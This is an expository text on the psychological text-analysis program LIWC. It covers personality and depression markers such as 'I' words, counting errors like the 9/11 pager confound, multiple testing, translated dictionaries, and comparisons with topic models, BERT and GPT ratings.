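Self-ratings can be wrong too, since few people like to describe themselves as unpleasant. Only two of the five observer studies allowed a comparison between self-ratings and observer ratings. In one, six observers rated each of 96 people, and their ratings correlated with the self-ratings at .21 to .41, depending on the trait. In the other, which had 942 people and one observer per person, the correlations were .03 to .13. Agreement was highest for extraversion in both studies. This fits the point in *Linguistic measures of personality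 in group discussions* that observers' accuracy depends partly on how visible a trait is.

The 38.5 percent is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only 1,637 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for swearing and agreeableness runs from −.71 to −.07. When the researchers added LIWC's broad categories, the explained variance rose from 38.5 to 48.0 percent, and for agreeableness from 39 to 64 percent. The broad categories mostly repeat the words of the narrow ones, so they should not add that much. For self-ratings, which came from about 84,000 people, the same step added only 0.2 points.

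Only 20 of the 260 possible pairs of a trait and a word category were reliably linked in both self-ratings and observer ratings. For example, people who used more anger words were rated less agreeable, and people who used more "I" words were rated less emotionally stable.

The researchers ended their supplement by running their own manuscript through LIWC, an exercise they called "silly and pointless." They described the joint personality of the six authors as "complicated." A third of the manuscript's words had more than six letters, a sign of high openness, but the same would be true of many journal articles.

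### Marker words for hidden motives

Self-ratings may be the wrong standard for some parts of personality. Psychologists who study implicit motives, such as an unconscious need for power, achievement or affiliation, expect questionnaires to miss them. They instead show people pictures, ask for a short story about each one, and have trained coders look for the motives in the stories. With two coders, coding the stories of 100 participants takes more than 80 hours.

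Schultheiss (2013), in *Are Implicit Motives Revealed in Mere Words?*, tested whether LIWC could replace human coders in scoring implicit motives. In one sample story, a sea captain is "highly accomplished" and has saved his crew from drowning. A coder scores "accomplished" as achievement, and a program could do the same. The coder also scores the rescue as power because the captain gave unsolicited help, which no single word in the story conveys.

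Schultheiss analyzed stories from 113 American and 100 German students. As he had predicted, anger words correlated with coded power (.24 for the Americans and .21 for the Germans), achievement words with coded achievement (.35 and .21), and words about friends with coded affiliation (.37 and .28). Single categories rarely had correlations above .35, which corresponds to 12 percent of the variance. Weighted combinations of two to five categories reached .35 to .54, but these figures are somewhat inflated because Schultheiss chose the categories and weights using the same stories.

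The combined scores were also poor at telling the motives apart. Among the Germans, the LIWC score for power correlated more strongly with the LIWC score for achievement (.49) than with the coders' score for power (.42). One reason is that the formulas for power and achievement both subtract points for tentative words such as "perhaps." The coding rules do not mention these words, but students with high scores on any of the three motives used fewer of them.

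In a small experiment, Schultheiss tested whether the scores respond when a motive changes. Thirty people each watched half an hour of *The Godfather Part II*, *The Bridges of Madison County* or a documentary about the Amazon, and wrote stories before and after. The LIWC score for affiliation rose after the romance and fell after the gangster film, and the difference was statistically significant. The score for power moved the other way, but not significantly. With ten people per film, the evidence is modest. Even so, an experiment like this can show that a motive affects word choice, which correlations with questionnaires cannot.

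The pictures strongly influenced the words people used. Among the Americans, differences between pictures accounted for half of the variance in leisure words. A researcher who wants to compare people on such categories has to give them all the same pictures.

### Do depressed people say "I" more?

Weintraub had noticed the link between "I" and depression by counting words by hand. *Language Use of Depressed and Depression-Vulnerable College Students* (Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker, 2004) tested it with a computer, comparing essays by currently depressed, formerly depressed and never-depressed students. The currently depressed students used more "I" words, more negative emotion words and slightly fewer positive emotion words than the never-depressed students.

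A theory from the 1980s predicted this. According to Tølbøll's summary in *Linguistic Features in Depression* (2019), someone who loses an important source of self-esteem, such as a partner, turns inward to deal with the loss. Some people can't stop focusing on themselves. They set themselves impossible standards and feel worse.

Later studies gave mixed results, so Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, pooled 21 correlations from 3,758 people. The average correlation was .13, with a margin of error of .03. They included many unpublished results, which matters because researchers often don't publish studies that find no effect. The published correlations were no higher than the unpublished ones.

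A correlation of .13 accounts for 1.7 percent of the variance. A study needs about 460 people to detect it four times out of five, and a study of 100 people will miss it about three times out of four. Many of the failures to replicate the finding may therefore be due to small samples.

Tølbøll's own meta-analysis, which used only studies that had assessed depression with an accepted test, found that depressed people used more "I" words than healthy people by .44 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a depressed person picked at random would outscore a healthy one about 62 percent of the time. The two meta-analyses are closer than they look, because the size of a correlation depends on how many of the people studied are depressed. A difference of .44 equals a correlation of about .21 when half are depressed, as is often roughly the case in studies comparing patients with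 healthy people, but only about .13 in a population where one person in ten is depressed.

The gap for negative emotion words was larger, at .72. Some of the depressed speakers were in therapy sessions, where people are expected to talk about what is wrong, which may have widened the gap. Across the studies that related word use to the severity of depression, negative emotion words correlated with severity at only .12.

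### Depression or general distress

A high rate of "I" words could be a sign of something broader than depression. In *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language*, Tackman and colleagues (2019) ran a preregistered analysis of data from 4,754 people at six labs in the United States and Germany. The correlation between depression and "I" words was .10. It shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, a lasting tendency toward bad feelings such as anxiety and anger. The link between negative emotionality and "I" words did not shrink in the same way when they controlled for depression. They concluded that frequent use of "I" is a sign of proneness to distress in general.

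Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that emotional stability, which is roughly the opposite of negative emotionality, correlated with "I" words at −.10.

Other LIWC categories have the same problem. *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, found 31 categories that correlated with loneliness, and 27 of them also correlated with depression, so a lonely user and a depressed one will often get similar scores. None of the correlations with depression was above .164.

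The link between "I" words and depression also depends on what people are writing about. Edwards and Holtzman suggested that it is as strong in writing as in speech, and as strong in public language as in private, according to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*. In Tackman's larger data set, the link disappeared only in impersonal texts. In *Me, myself, and I*, people with more symptoms used more "I" words when they recalled bad memories but not when they recalled good ones. The correlations for bad memories were .46 and .58 in two groups. Among patients with major depression, the correlation was −.03, possibly because patients who are all seriously ill differ less in severity, which would weaken a correlation within that group.

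*Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents* reports that "I" words in adolescents' smartphone messages were significantly linked to symptom scores but not to a diagnosis of depression. *Fabla*, a paper on collecting spoken diaries, reports a correlation of .31 among 73 people, which is high for this literature. The correlation was not significant in typed diaries, and the .31 was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the 36 comparisons they made between language and psychological measures.

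### Race and language

Sunny Rai and colleagues compared matched groups of Black and White American social media users in *Key Language Markers of Depression on Social Media Depend on Race* (2024). White users who were more depressed used more "I" words, but Black users who were more depressed did not. Machine learning models also predicted depression poorly for Black users, even when trained only on Black users' posts, so the problem is not limited to one word list. Black users may express depression in other ways, or they may be less willing to express it on a public site. Whatever the reason, a pooled correlation of .13 can include a group for whom the correlation is about zero.

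"I" words are also a weaker marker of depression in some languages. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that they contributed little to detecting depression. Its explanation is that depressed Weibo users often leave out sentence subjects, and that Chinese speakers also use first-person pronouns to show closeness to the person they are addressing. Korean speakers often drop pronouns too, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between "I" words and severity in Korean patients with bipolar disorder.

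Negative emotion words have been better indicators of depression in Turkish and Chinese samples. In *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, Turkish teenagers at three clinics completed unfinished sentences. Their use of negative emotion words correlated with depressive symptoms at .31, .35 and .36, while first-person words had no link with symptoms. These correlations are much higher than those in the study of Facebook posts, possibly because everyone did the same kind of task. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, students with depressive symptoms used more negative words than the others when describing both a sad memory (2.0 percent against 1.5) and a happy one (1.5 against 0.9).

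### "Always" and "never"

Therapists have long associated depression with black-and-white thinking, so absolutist words such as "always," "nothing" and "completely" may be another marker. Mohammed Al-Mosaiwi and Tom Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, found that members of online forums about anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts used more of these words than members of other forums. An earlier study of Sylvia Plath's diaries and other works had suggested a similar pattern, according to *Text-Based Detection of the Risk of Depression*.

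Depression forums are a weak test of the link between absolutist words and depression. Members may not have been diagnosed, and they go there to write about their worst moments, so their words may reflect the subject as much as their habits of thought. LIWC's older certainty category, which included "always" and "never," correlated at only −.01 with self-rated emotional stability in Koutsoumpis's data. That category mixed absolutist words with others, so the result doesn't refute the link. A fairer test would count LIWC-22's all-or-nothing words in texts that depressed and healthy people write on the same assigned topic.

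### What a correlation of .13 means for screening

Popular accounts of this research, such as the World Economic Forum's *People with Depression Use Language Differently* (2018), describe depression as noticeable in how a person speaks and writes. Suppose the researcher with the thousand diarists takes this literally and looks for people who need help by flagging the diarists with the highest "I" scores. Assume that 100 of the diarists are depressed, that both "I" use and depression follow a bell curve, and that the two correlate at .13.

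| People flagged | Depressed people among them | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 10 |
| 300 | 38 | 30 |

If the researcher flags 100 people, 14 are depressed and 86 are not, while 86 other diarists who are depressed go unnoticed. Flagging 300 people finds 38 of the depressed diarists but produces 262 false alarms. In a group for whom the correlation is zero, as it may be for Black Americans, about 10 of the first 100 people flagged would be depressed, which is no better than choosing at random.

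Where depression is more common, a larger share of the people flagged will be depressed, even though the score is no more informative. At a clinic where 30 percent of people are depressed, the 100 highest scorers out of 1,000 would include about 38 depressed people, compared with about 30 in a random 100.

Tølbøll cites research showing that general practitioners recognize depression in only half of the patients who have it and wrongly identify it in 19 percent of those who don't, and takes this as a reason to look for new methods. Among the thousand diarists, doctors with these error rates would flag 221 people, 50 of whom would be depressed. The 221 diarists with the highest "I" scores would include about 29 depressed people, and a random 221 would include 22. The doctors would therefore identify depression much better than the word count.

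Combining many categories works better than counting "I" alone, and the evidence for "I" alone comes from group averages. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of reviews, calls first-person language the most consistent language cue for depression, but a consistent cue can still be weak. With enough people writing in the same setting, the group difference in "I" use is good evidence about how depression affects attention. A researcher who wants to know which diarists are depressed would do better to give them the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard 21-item questionnaire about symptoms such as hopelessness and disturbed sleep.

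## Where counting words goes wrong

Word scores correlate weakly with depression, partly because people differ in so many other ways and partly because LIWC miscounts. Some miscounts affect everyone about equally, adding noise that makes a real correlation look smaller. Others are more common in one group, one week or one kind of text, and can create a correlation where none exists.

### Words with several meanings

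LIWC's 2007 dictionary lists "sick" under both negative emotion and the body. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that many young people on social media use the word as praise. A researcher comparing teenagers with their parents could therefore wrongly conclude that the teenagers were unhappier and more preoccupied with their health.

Eichstaedt and colleagues looked up the most frequent words in the 2007 categories in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word senses, and found seven categories in which the most common meaning did not fit the label. "Honey," for example, was among the most common words in the friends category, although it usually means the food. They found no such mismatches in the 2015 dictionary. But the test is lenient, since "love" would pass it despite being one of the three words that reversed the result of the county well-being study.

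Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, measured how often LIWC miscounts emotion words. They drew 1,000 uses of words on the 2007 emotion lists from 12.7 million Facebook posts. Three judges decided whether each sentence would convey less of the emotion without the word. By majority vote, LIWC was right 70.4 percent of the time. The judges were generous, since they accepted "happy" in "Happy New Year" as a sign of positive emotion. (Sun and colleagues report a check with the same design and the same error rate, which is probably this one.)

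One annotator then sorted 100 of the wrong cases by cause:

| Cause | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | "living in a music video" | 38 |
| Wrong part of speech | "well, we cant afford to go" | 15 |
| Negation | "don't be afraid to fail" | 16 |
| Wishing for the feeling | "I wish I could … be happy" | 6 |
| Stem that matches too much | "number," caught by a stem meant for "numb" | 5 |
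| Other, such as sarcasm | | 24 |

The cases add up to 104, presumably because a few had two causes. Wrong meanings and wrong parts of speech account for about half, and negations and wishes for 21 percent.

Schwartz and colleagues tried to fix the problem by dropping ambiguous words. They gave each word a score:

(share of uses in its most common part of speech × share of those in its most common sense)²

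A word that is a verb in 80 percent of its uses, and has its main meaning in 90 percent of those, scores (.8 × .9)², or .52. Keeping only words that scored above .50 raised LIWC's accuracy from 70.4 to 77.3 percent, but left only 471 of the 1,000 uses. A stricter cutoff of .90 left 237 and was no more accurate. Losing half the words would be a serious problem for the researcher with the thousand diarists, most of whom already have few emotion words to count, though it hardly matters with a billion tweets. The filter also kept "lol," another of the words that caused errors in the county study, because the researchers had no data on its senses.

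### Grammar and missing words

One function word can do several grammatical jobs, and LIWC can't tell them apart, although Eichstaedt and colleagues write that function words do not have the kind of ambiguity described above. Hunter and Grant checked 15 LIWC-22 categories by hand in 2,771 words from eight users of a white nationalist forum. In the table, precision is the share of words LIWC counted in a category that belonged there, and recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of words belonging in a category that LIWC counted.

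| Category | Words counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 231 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Prepositions | 352 | 80.7% | 100% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 280 | 49.6% | 99.3% |
| Emotion | 55 | 98.2% | 58.7% |
| Anger | 10 | 100% | 41.7% |

LIWC identified personal pronouns almost perfectly, which is reassuring for the research on "I." It was less accurate with auxiliary verbs because it counts "have" as an auxiliary even in "having a rebellious attitude," where it is the main verb. These errors affect the Analytic score, which subtracts the auxiliary verb count. The score can still predict grades because it was developed with the same kind of count, but the errors weaken any explanation that relies on auxiliary verbs as a grammatical class.

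LIWC's errors in the emotion categories were mostly words missing from its lists. Other categories had gaps too. The power list includes "battle" but not "fight", and the cognition list includes "true" but not "fact". The dictionary also misspelled a derogatory racial term, so the program missed it 20 times in these posts. Hunter and Grant had to judge which missing words belonged in each category, and other readers might choose differently. The 98 percent precision for emotion words comes from only 55 words. It is far higher than the 70 percent on Facebook, perhaps because the LIWC-22 lists are narrower.

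If a dictionary misses words that express a concept, a researcher can read a sample of the texts, note the missing words, and put them in a custom dictionary. The researcher should choose the words before looking at the outcome, or the list will fit that set of texts too well.

### Negation

On the Facebook figures, a program that discarded every negated or wished-for emotion would still get about one in four of the remaining words wrong. The errors therefore go beyond phrases like "not happy," which people new to LIWC often worry about most.

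Negation is also hard to handle with word lists. LIWC-22 matches phrases, so a custom dictionary could include "not happy" as a separate entry. That entry would not catch Hunter and Grant's example "I don't think I am upset," where the negation comes four words before the emotion word.

Whether counting a negated word is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If someone tells a friend not to be afraid, counting "afraid" in the anxiety category is right for measuring attention to fear but wrong for measuring the writer's feelings. These errors may also vary between people. A depressed diarist who often writes "not happy" and "no fun" will score higher on positive emotion than one who never mentions happiness.

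### A few words that dominate a category

The most common words in a language are far more common than the rest. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. In English, the word at rank *r* makes up roughly 0.1/*r* of all words, down to about rank 1,000. This gives 10 percent for "the," 5 percent for "be" and 3.3 percent for "to." The first 96 ranks add up to 51 percent, and the 96 most common words did make up just over half of all words in the Facebook posts that Eichstaedt and colleagues studied.

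A few words can also supply much of a category's count. In the 2007 dictionary, two or three words supplied half of the counts in the friends category and half in the sexual category, and the leading words in both were ambiguous. The positive emotion list had 406 entries, but in the Facebook posts that Schwartz and colleagues used, "love" appeared about 798,000 times, nearly five times as often as "thank," the 15th most frequent entry.

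A few words can therefore determine most of a category's score, even when its word list is long. If one group of couples scores higher on friendship than another, they may have more friends, or they may call each other "honey" more often. Averages such as 70 percent accuracy also hide this problem, because a category can be mostly right in one set of texts and mostly wrong in another, depending on how the writers use its most common word.

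The simplest remedy is to list the words LIWC counted, most frequent first, and repeat the analysis without the top one or two. If the result disappears, it depended on those words and needs a different name, though it may still be interesting. Researchers should decide on this check in advance, because anyone who drops words after seeing the result can probably find some whose removal improves it.

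### The pagers of September 11

In 2010 the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published a study of messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on September 11, 2001. They used LIWC to measure the percentage of words related to sadness, anxiety and anger, and averaged the results over half-hour windows, as *Emotions in pagers after 9/11* explains. They found little sadness, several short bursts of anxiety, and anger that rose all day. They concluded that people "steadily became angrier."

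The data contained many technical codes, so the researchers counted only words that LIWC recognized. This removed the codes but not automatic messages in plain English.

Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University, studies courage and hoped to find signs of it in the same messages. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, she opened them in Excel, which shows each message on its own line, and noticed one that appeared thousands of times. It was an instruction to reboot a computer in a certain cabinet, and it included the word "CRITICAL." LIWC had "critical" on its anger list, presumably because critical people find fault, but in this message the word meant "urgent."

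Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 messages for every word on the anger list and found 16,624 matches. Of these, 5,974 (36 percent) came from near-identical reboot messages that a computer sent to a single pager. The first arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving about 46 of them every five minutes. People were also sending fewer messages, so the computer's share of the traffic kept growing and reached about one message in six by the end of the period. If everyone else was using anger words at their average rate for the hours after the attack, the computer was then producing about five times as many "angry" words as all the people combined.

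When Pury removed the reboot messages, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message fell from .84 to .20. People used more anger words after the first plane hit, about 0.039 per message compared with 0.019 before, but the rate showed no significant trend from then on.

In *Automatic or the people?*, Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) replied to Pury's letter. According to Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, they accepted that the automated messages "did distort our findings for anger" but said that the results for sadness and anxiety still stood. They also noted that Pury's analysis agreed with theirs about the jump after the first attack. Even that jump is hard to interpret, because messages passing on news of the attacks would contain violent words whether or not the senders were angry. Pury also removed only one pager's messages, so other automated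 messages may remain.

If people had written all the messages, an occasional misread "critical" would have been a small error spread over the whole day. A computer turned the error into a trend by repeating the word hundreds of times an hour from noon onward. Pury advises researchers to treat each message as a separate unit, read samples of each important word in context and look for repeated mistakes. Searching for duplicate messages before scoring would also have caught this case, as would scoring each pager first and then averaging over pagers, so that each pager counts equally. Email signatures, automatic replies and reposts can cause the same problem.

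### Topic and genre

Word use also varies with the setting. In the LIWC-22 manual's reference texts, "I" words make up 7.5 percent of conversation and 0.7 percent of *New York Times* articles. Suppose a politician's archive for one year is 30 percent conversation and 70 percent formal prose. At those rates, 2.7 percent of its words are "I" words. The next year the archive is half conversation, perhaps because her staff started transcribing her interviews, and the figure rises to 4.1 percent. A researcher could report that her self-focus grew by half, even though she talks and writes the same way as before.

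Topic can mislead in the same way within a single genre. Eichstaedt and colleagues found that men's Facebook posts scored higher than women's on word lists for hostility and aggression. When they looked at which words appeared together in the men's posts, they found that much of the hostility seemed to come from sports, games and political debate, with words such as "battle," "fight" and "lose." A man who writes that his team got destroyed may be in a bad mood without being a hostile person.

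Researchers can control for genre by scoring each genre separately and comparing conversation only with conversation. If they need a single number for each year, they can give each genre the same weight every year, whatever its share of the archive. Topic is harder to control because people choose what to write about. The best solution is to assign everyone the same task, as psychologists do in laboratory studies, but this is impossible with texts that already exist.

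### Short texts and small samples

Measuring how often someone uses rare words takes a lot of text. A diarist who used anxiety words at the average rate in LIWC-22's reference texts would have to write about 7,700 words, or 38 entries of 200 words, to produce ten of them. Even then, the count would typically vary by about three through chance.

Short texts are also overrepresented at the extremes of any ranking by word percentage. One anxiety word in a 50-word text is 2 percent, while a 2,000-word text needs 40 anxiety words to reach the same rate. A list of the "most anxious" writers in a collection of texts of mixed lengths will therefore consist largely of people who wrote very little. LIWC also leaves some summary scores blank for very short texts, so an analysis of Clout or Analytic may drop more depressed diarists than others if the depressed ones write shorter entries.

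Eichstaedt and colleagues estimated how much text a study needs. They took Facebook users who had completed a personality questionnaire, drew random samples of different sizes, and counted how many of LIWC2015's 73 categories had a significant link with age, gender or personality. They considered about ten categories enough for interesting findings. The table shows roughly how many words per person that took:

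| People in the study | Age and gender | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4,000 | not reached |
| 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 170 |

A sample of 150 people was too small to study personality, even when the researchers used all of their posts, an average of about 4,100 words per person. Even with all the posts, they needed 400 people for conscientiousness and 1,100 for neuroticism, the tendency toward negative feelings and the trait most relevant to studying distress.

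Adding people to a study helps more than collecting more words from each person. Five thousand people with 170 words each write 850,000 words in total, while a thousand people need to write between one and four million words in total for a similar result. This is because a person's tenth post mostly repeats the habits of the first nine, while a new person adds another personality to the sample. By this standard, a thousand diarists with one 200-word entry each are too few for an exploratory study of personality, and a week of entries from each would only just reach the lower end of the range.

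These thresholds apply to studies that search all the categories for patterns. An experiment that predicts a change in one common category may need much less text. Passing a threshold shows only that some links exist, not that they are strong.

### A hundred tests at once

LIWC-22 reports on over 100 categories, which makes it tempting for researchers to correlate all of them with whatever they are studying. By the usual standard, a correlation is significant if one at least that strong would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. If no category is related to the outcome, 100 such tests will still produce five significant results on average. A researcher who tries three outcomes and two versions of the dictionary runs 600 tests and can expect 30 significant results by chance.

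Overlap between categories makes chance correlations look more convincing. If sadness words happen to correlate with an outcome, the three broader categories that contain them may correlate with it too. Four significant results look like a pattern, although they all come from the same coincidence.

Eichstaedt and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the results by their p-values, the probabilities of getting results at least that strong by chance, from smallest to largest, and compares the one at rank *k* with a stricter limit:

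.05 × *k* / number of tests

With 100 tests, the limit is .0005 for the smallest p-value and .005 for the tenth smallest. The correction accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with all smaller ones. This is meant to keep false findings to about 5 percent of those accepted. Even so, Eichstaedt and colleagues treat the surviving results only as leads.

A study needs about 195 people to detect a true correlation of .2 four times out of five with a single test, but about 460 if the result has to meet the corrected limit of .0005. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by naming the one or two categories they care about before they run the program. They can also search all the categories in half of their data and test only the promising ones in the other half.

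### Other languages

All these problems exist in English, the language LIWC was written for. Translating the dictionary creates others, which *Beyond English* (Kučera and Mehl, 2022) explains.

Some languages use word endings where English uses separate words. The Finnish word "autoissanikin" means "also in my cars." In the English phrase, LIWC would count "in" as a preposition and "my" as a pronoun, each 25 percent of the phrase's four words. In the Finnish word, it would count neither. LIWC's stems don't help, because a stem matches the beginning of a word and the Finnish "my" is near the end. A Finnish text also has fewer words than its English equivalent, which raises the percentage for every category that still has matches. So Finnish writers may appear to use fewer pronouns and more emotion words than English writers who say the same things.

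Czech endings can change a word's part of speech. Adding endings to "uč" ("teach!") gives the words for "to teach," "teacher" and "teaching." A dictionary entry for the stem would match them all, which would suit a category about school but not a category of verbs. Listing every form would solve this, but the dictionary would become enormous and would miss any form its makers forgot.

Translated words may not be equivalent, even when a translated dictionary has good coverage. Kučera and Mehl describe a study of 24 emotion concepts in nearly 2,500 languages. Anger was closely related to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and to pride in Austronesian languages. Some Austronesian languages also use the same word for pity and love. A translated anger list could match many words in these languages and still measure something other than anger.

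Another study in their review compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. Number and family words matched well in meaning from one language to another, and emotion words matched much less well. Prepositions matched worst of any part of speech. This is a problem for LIWC in particular, because its makers consider function words, which include prepositions, the most revealing part of the dictionary. Word meanings differ even within English. "Old" has more to do with age in Australia and with the past in the United States.

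Researchers should not compare raw percentages across languages. Comparing Finnish diarists with one another is safer, for example to see whether the more depressed ones use more negative words, as they do in English. Researchers can also score the same texts in the original and in a professional translation, using each language's own dictionary. If the texts that rank high on anger in one language don't rank high in the other, the two anger lists are measuring different things. Translating everything into English first avoids a second dictionary, but then the translator chooses the pronouns and articles.

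### Do the errors average out?

LIWC's makers expect errors like misreading "mad" to matter less as the amount of text grows, but Hunter and Grant doubt it. Which side is right depends on whether the groups being compared have the same errors.

Suppose 2.0 percent of depressed people's words express negative emotion, compared with 1.5 percent of other people's. If LIWC wrongly counts another 0.8 percent in both groups, they score 2.8 and 2.3, and the difference is still correct. A larger sample then helps by reducing the random variation in both scores. But suppose the other people are also younger and use "sick" and "damn" as praise, so LIWC wrongly counts another 1.5 percent of their words. They now score 3.0, and the depressed group seems less negative. As with the county tweets, a larger sample will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong result.

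The defence that errors average out works for comparisons between large groups whose members write in similar ways, about similar things, in the same kind of setting. It works better for categories with many moderately common words than for those that depend on two or three. The pager study had over a quarter of a million messages, but its errors did not average out because almost all of them came after 11:42 in the morning.

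The defence is much weaker when the text comes from one person. A diarist who says "mad" when she means "very" will do so in every entry, so analysing more of her writing doesn't reduce the error. A police officer who uses LIWC to assess a suspect has the same problem.

The study's evidence doesn't settle the question for groups. It tested whether LIWC's counts are accurate, and a few clear failures were enough to show that some are not. But it combined the errors of all eight users, so its figures don't show whether LIWC made more mistakes with some writers than with others.

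### A checking routine

Hunter and Grant argue that correcting LIWC's output by hand would take away its main advantage, which is speed. That is true if somebody has to check every word, but checking a sample is often enough to find the worst problems. The researcher with the thousand diarists could do the following in a few days:

1. Before running LIWC, write down which categories should matter and in which direction, and note the exact release and dictionary.
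2. Sort the texts alphabetically and look for duplicates, templates and quoted material. Give each person one score, however many texts they wrote.
3. Check the word count, the coverage and the share of zeros in each category. Combine a person's short texts, or leave out categories where most people score zero.
4. List the ten most frequent words that LIWC counted in each important category, and repeat the analysis without the top two.
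5. Take 100 counted words at random from each group under comparison and have two people read them in context without knowing which group they came from. With 100 words, an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so only a gap of more than about 13 points between two groups is clear evidence that their errors differ.
6. Compare only texts of the same genre and language, and read a few dozen from each group to see whether their topics differ.
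7. Correct for every test, including those that came to nothing, and report how many there were.

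## Dictionaries compared with machine learning and language models

Checking LIWC's output catches many errors, but it can't reveal what the word lists leave out. Eichstaedt and colleagues found that introverted Facebook users wrote more than others about computers, Japanese comics and books, subjects that none of the three dictionaries they tested covered well. Open-vocabulary methods can find such patterns because they start from the texts rather than a list. Newer methods use neural networks, which also take into account the rest of the sentence a word appears in.

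### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest open-vocabulary method correlates every common word and phrase with the trait of interest. Eichstaedt and colleagues did this with nearly 12,000 words and phrases. Because it involves so many tests, the method needs about 3,000 people to produce a useful set of personality findings, compared with 750 for LIWC.

A topic model shrinks the problem by grouping words. In the most common kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, the researcher chooses the number of topics, and the algorithm sorts every word in a large collection of texts so that words from the same documents tend to end up together. It can put "belt" in one topic with "asteroid" and in another with "buckle." When Eichstaedt and colleagues asked for 50 topics, the senses of "play" stayed mixed. With 500, ball games, music and video games separated. A person's score on a topic is

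topic score = sum over all words of (word's share of the person's text × topic's share of that word)

Suppose a topic model assigns 60 percent of the uses of "xbox" and 20 percent of the uses of "play" to a gaming topic. If 0.1 percent of a person's words are "xbox" and 0.5 percent are "play," that person's gaming score is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. A LIWC category would count every use of "play" or none. But the topic model applies the same percentages to everyone, so a pianist who often writes "play" also gets a higher gaming score.

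Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers. A neural network learns them by predicting missing words from their neighbors, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Google's 2018 BERT model gives a word different numbers in different sentences, which separates the verb in "they played soccer" from the noun in "they went to the play." The individual numbers don't correspond to named categories, so the researcher needs data from people whose trait is already known to fit a regression that predicts a score from the numbers.

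A large language model (LLM) can score text given only an instruction. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models to rate how negative or positive a headline was with a number from 1 to 7.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC | Texts | Percentages for named categories |
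| Topics | Texts and a large collection to learn from | Scores for unnamed topics |
| Embeddings and regression | Texts and known scores for some writers | Predicted scores for other writers |
| LLM as rater | Texts and an instruction | A rating of each text |

### Predicting personality from Facebook posts

Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the methods on 65,896 Facebook users who had written at least 1,000 words each and filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five traits. For the dictionaries and topics, they fitted a regression to nine-tenths of the users, predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted everyone's scores. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values.

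| Method | Number of measures | Big Five average | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICTION, a dictionary for political speech | 31 | .23 | .56 |
| LIWC2015 | 73 | .28 | .65 |
| General Inquirer | 182 | .29 | .68 |
| Topics | 2,000 | .37 | .81 |
| BERT embeddings | 768 | .39 | not given |

The General Inquirer, whose dictionaries date from the 1960s, did as well as LIWC, though it needed more than twice as many categories.

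The BERT figure is not directly comparable with the others. It comes from a different study of the same Facebook data, and that study corrected it for unreliable measurement, which makes a correlation larger. Eichstaedt and colleagues give the reliability as .734. If the other study divided by that number, the uncorrected correlation is about .29, and if it divided by the square root, about .33. Both are below the .37 for topics, so the fair comparison is between LIWC at .28 and topics at .37.

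The gap is modest partly because personality questionnaires are imperfect measures and cover much of life that never reaches Facebook. The topics did far better than LIWC at predicting age, which is much easier to measure accurately. Their errors would typically be 41 percent smaller than those from guessing the average age, compared with 24 percent smaller for LIWC. For personality, the figures are only 7 and 4 percent. The topics evidently contain much more information than the LIWC categories, but little of it helps predict how people answer a personality questionnaire.

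The design also suited LIWC. Users had written thousands of words on average, so many random miscounts canceled out. The regression could also use categories that don't measure what their names suggest. If a positive emotion score mostly reflects how often people write "lol," the regression weights the score by how well "lol" predicts the outcome, and the prediction doesn't suffer. A researcher who interprets the same score as happiness, however, could be misled.

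### Rating single texts

When a dictionary scores a single text, its errors have little chance to cancel out. Rathje and colleagues tested three GPT models on 47,925 texts in 12 languages that people had already labeled, but compared the models with dictionaries on only 213 of those texts, all English news headlines. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with people's ratings at .77 for how positive a headline was and at .59 to .70 for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The dictionary scores correlated at .22 to .30. The positivity score (.30) came from LIWC, and the four emotion scores came from another word list.

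The dictionaries likely did poorly because headlines are short. A headline about a factory closing is bad news, but it may not contain any word from a list of negative emotions. Negation does not explain the poor results, because the scoring reversed any emotion word that closely followed a "not."

These results are out of date because OpenAI has since released much stronger models. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a later study in *Information Systems Research*, used GPT-4o, which is also no longer new. It reports results as AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with some quality above a random text without it. AUC is .5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The fine-tuned BERT models had extra training on labeled examples of each task.

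| What the method had to detect | Dictionary | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience in tweets | .72 | .99 | .95 |
| Empathy in companies' earnings calls | .67 | .92 | .94 |
| Positive or negative financial news | .72 | .999 | over .999 |
| Writer's anxiety | .67 | .73 | .72 |
| Writer's trust | .67 | .85 | .84 |
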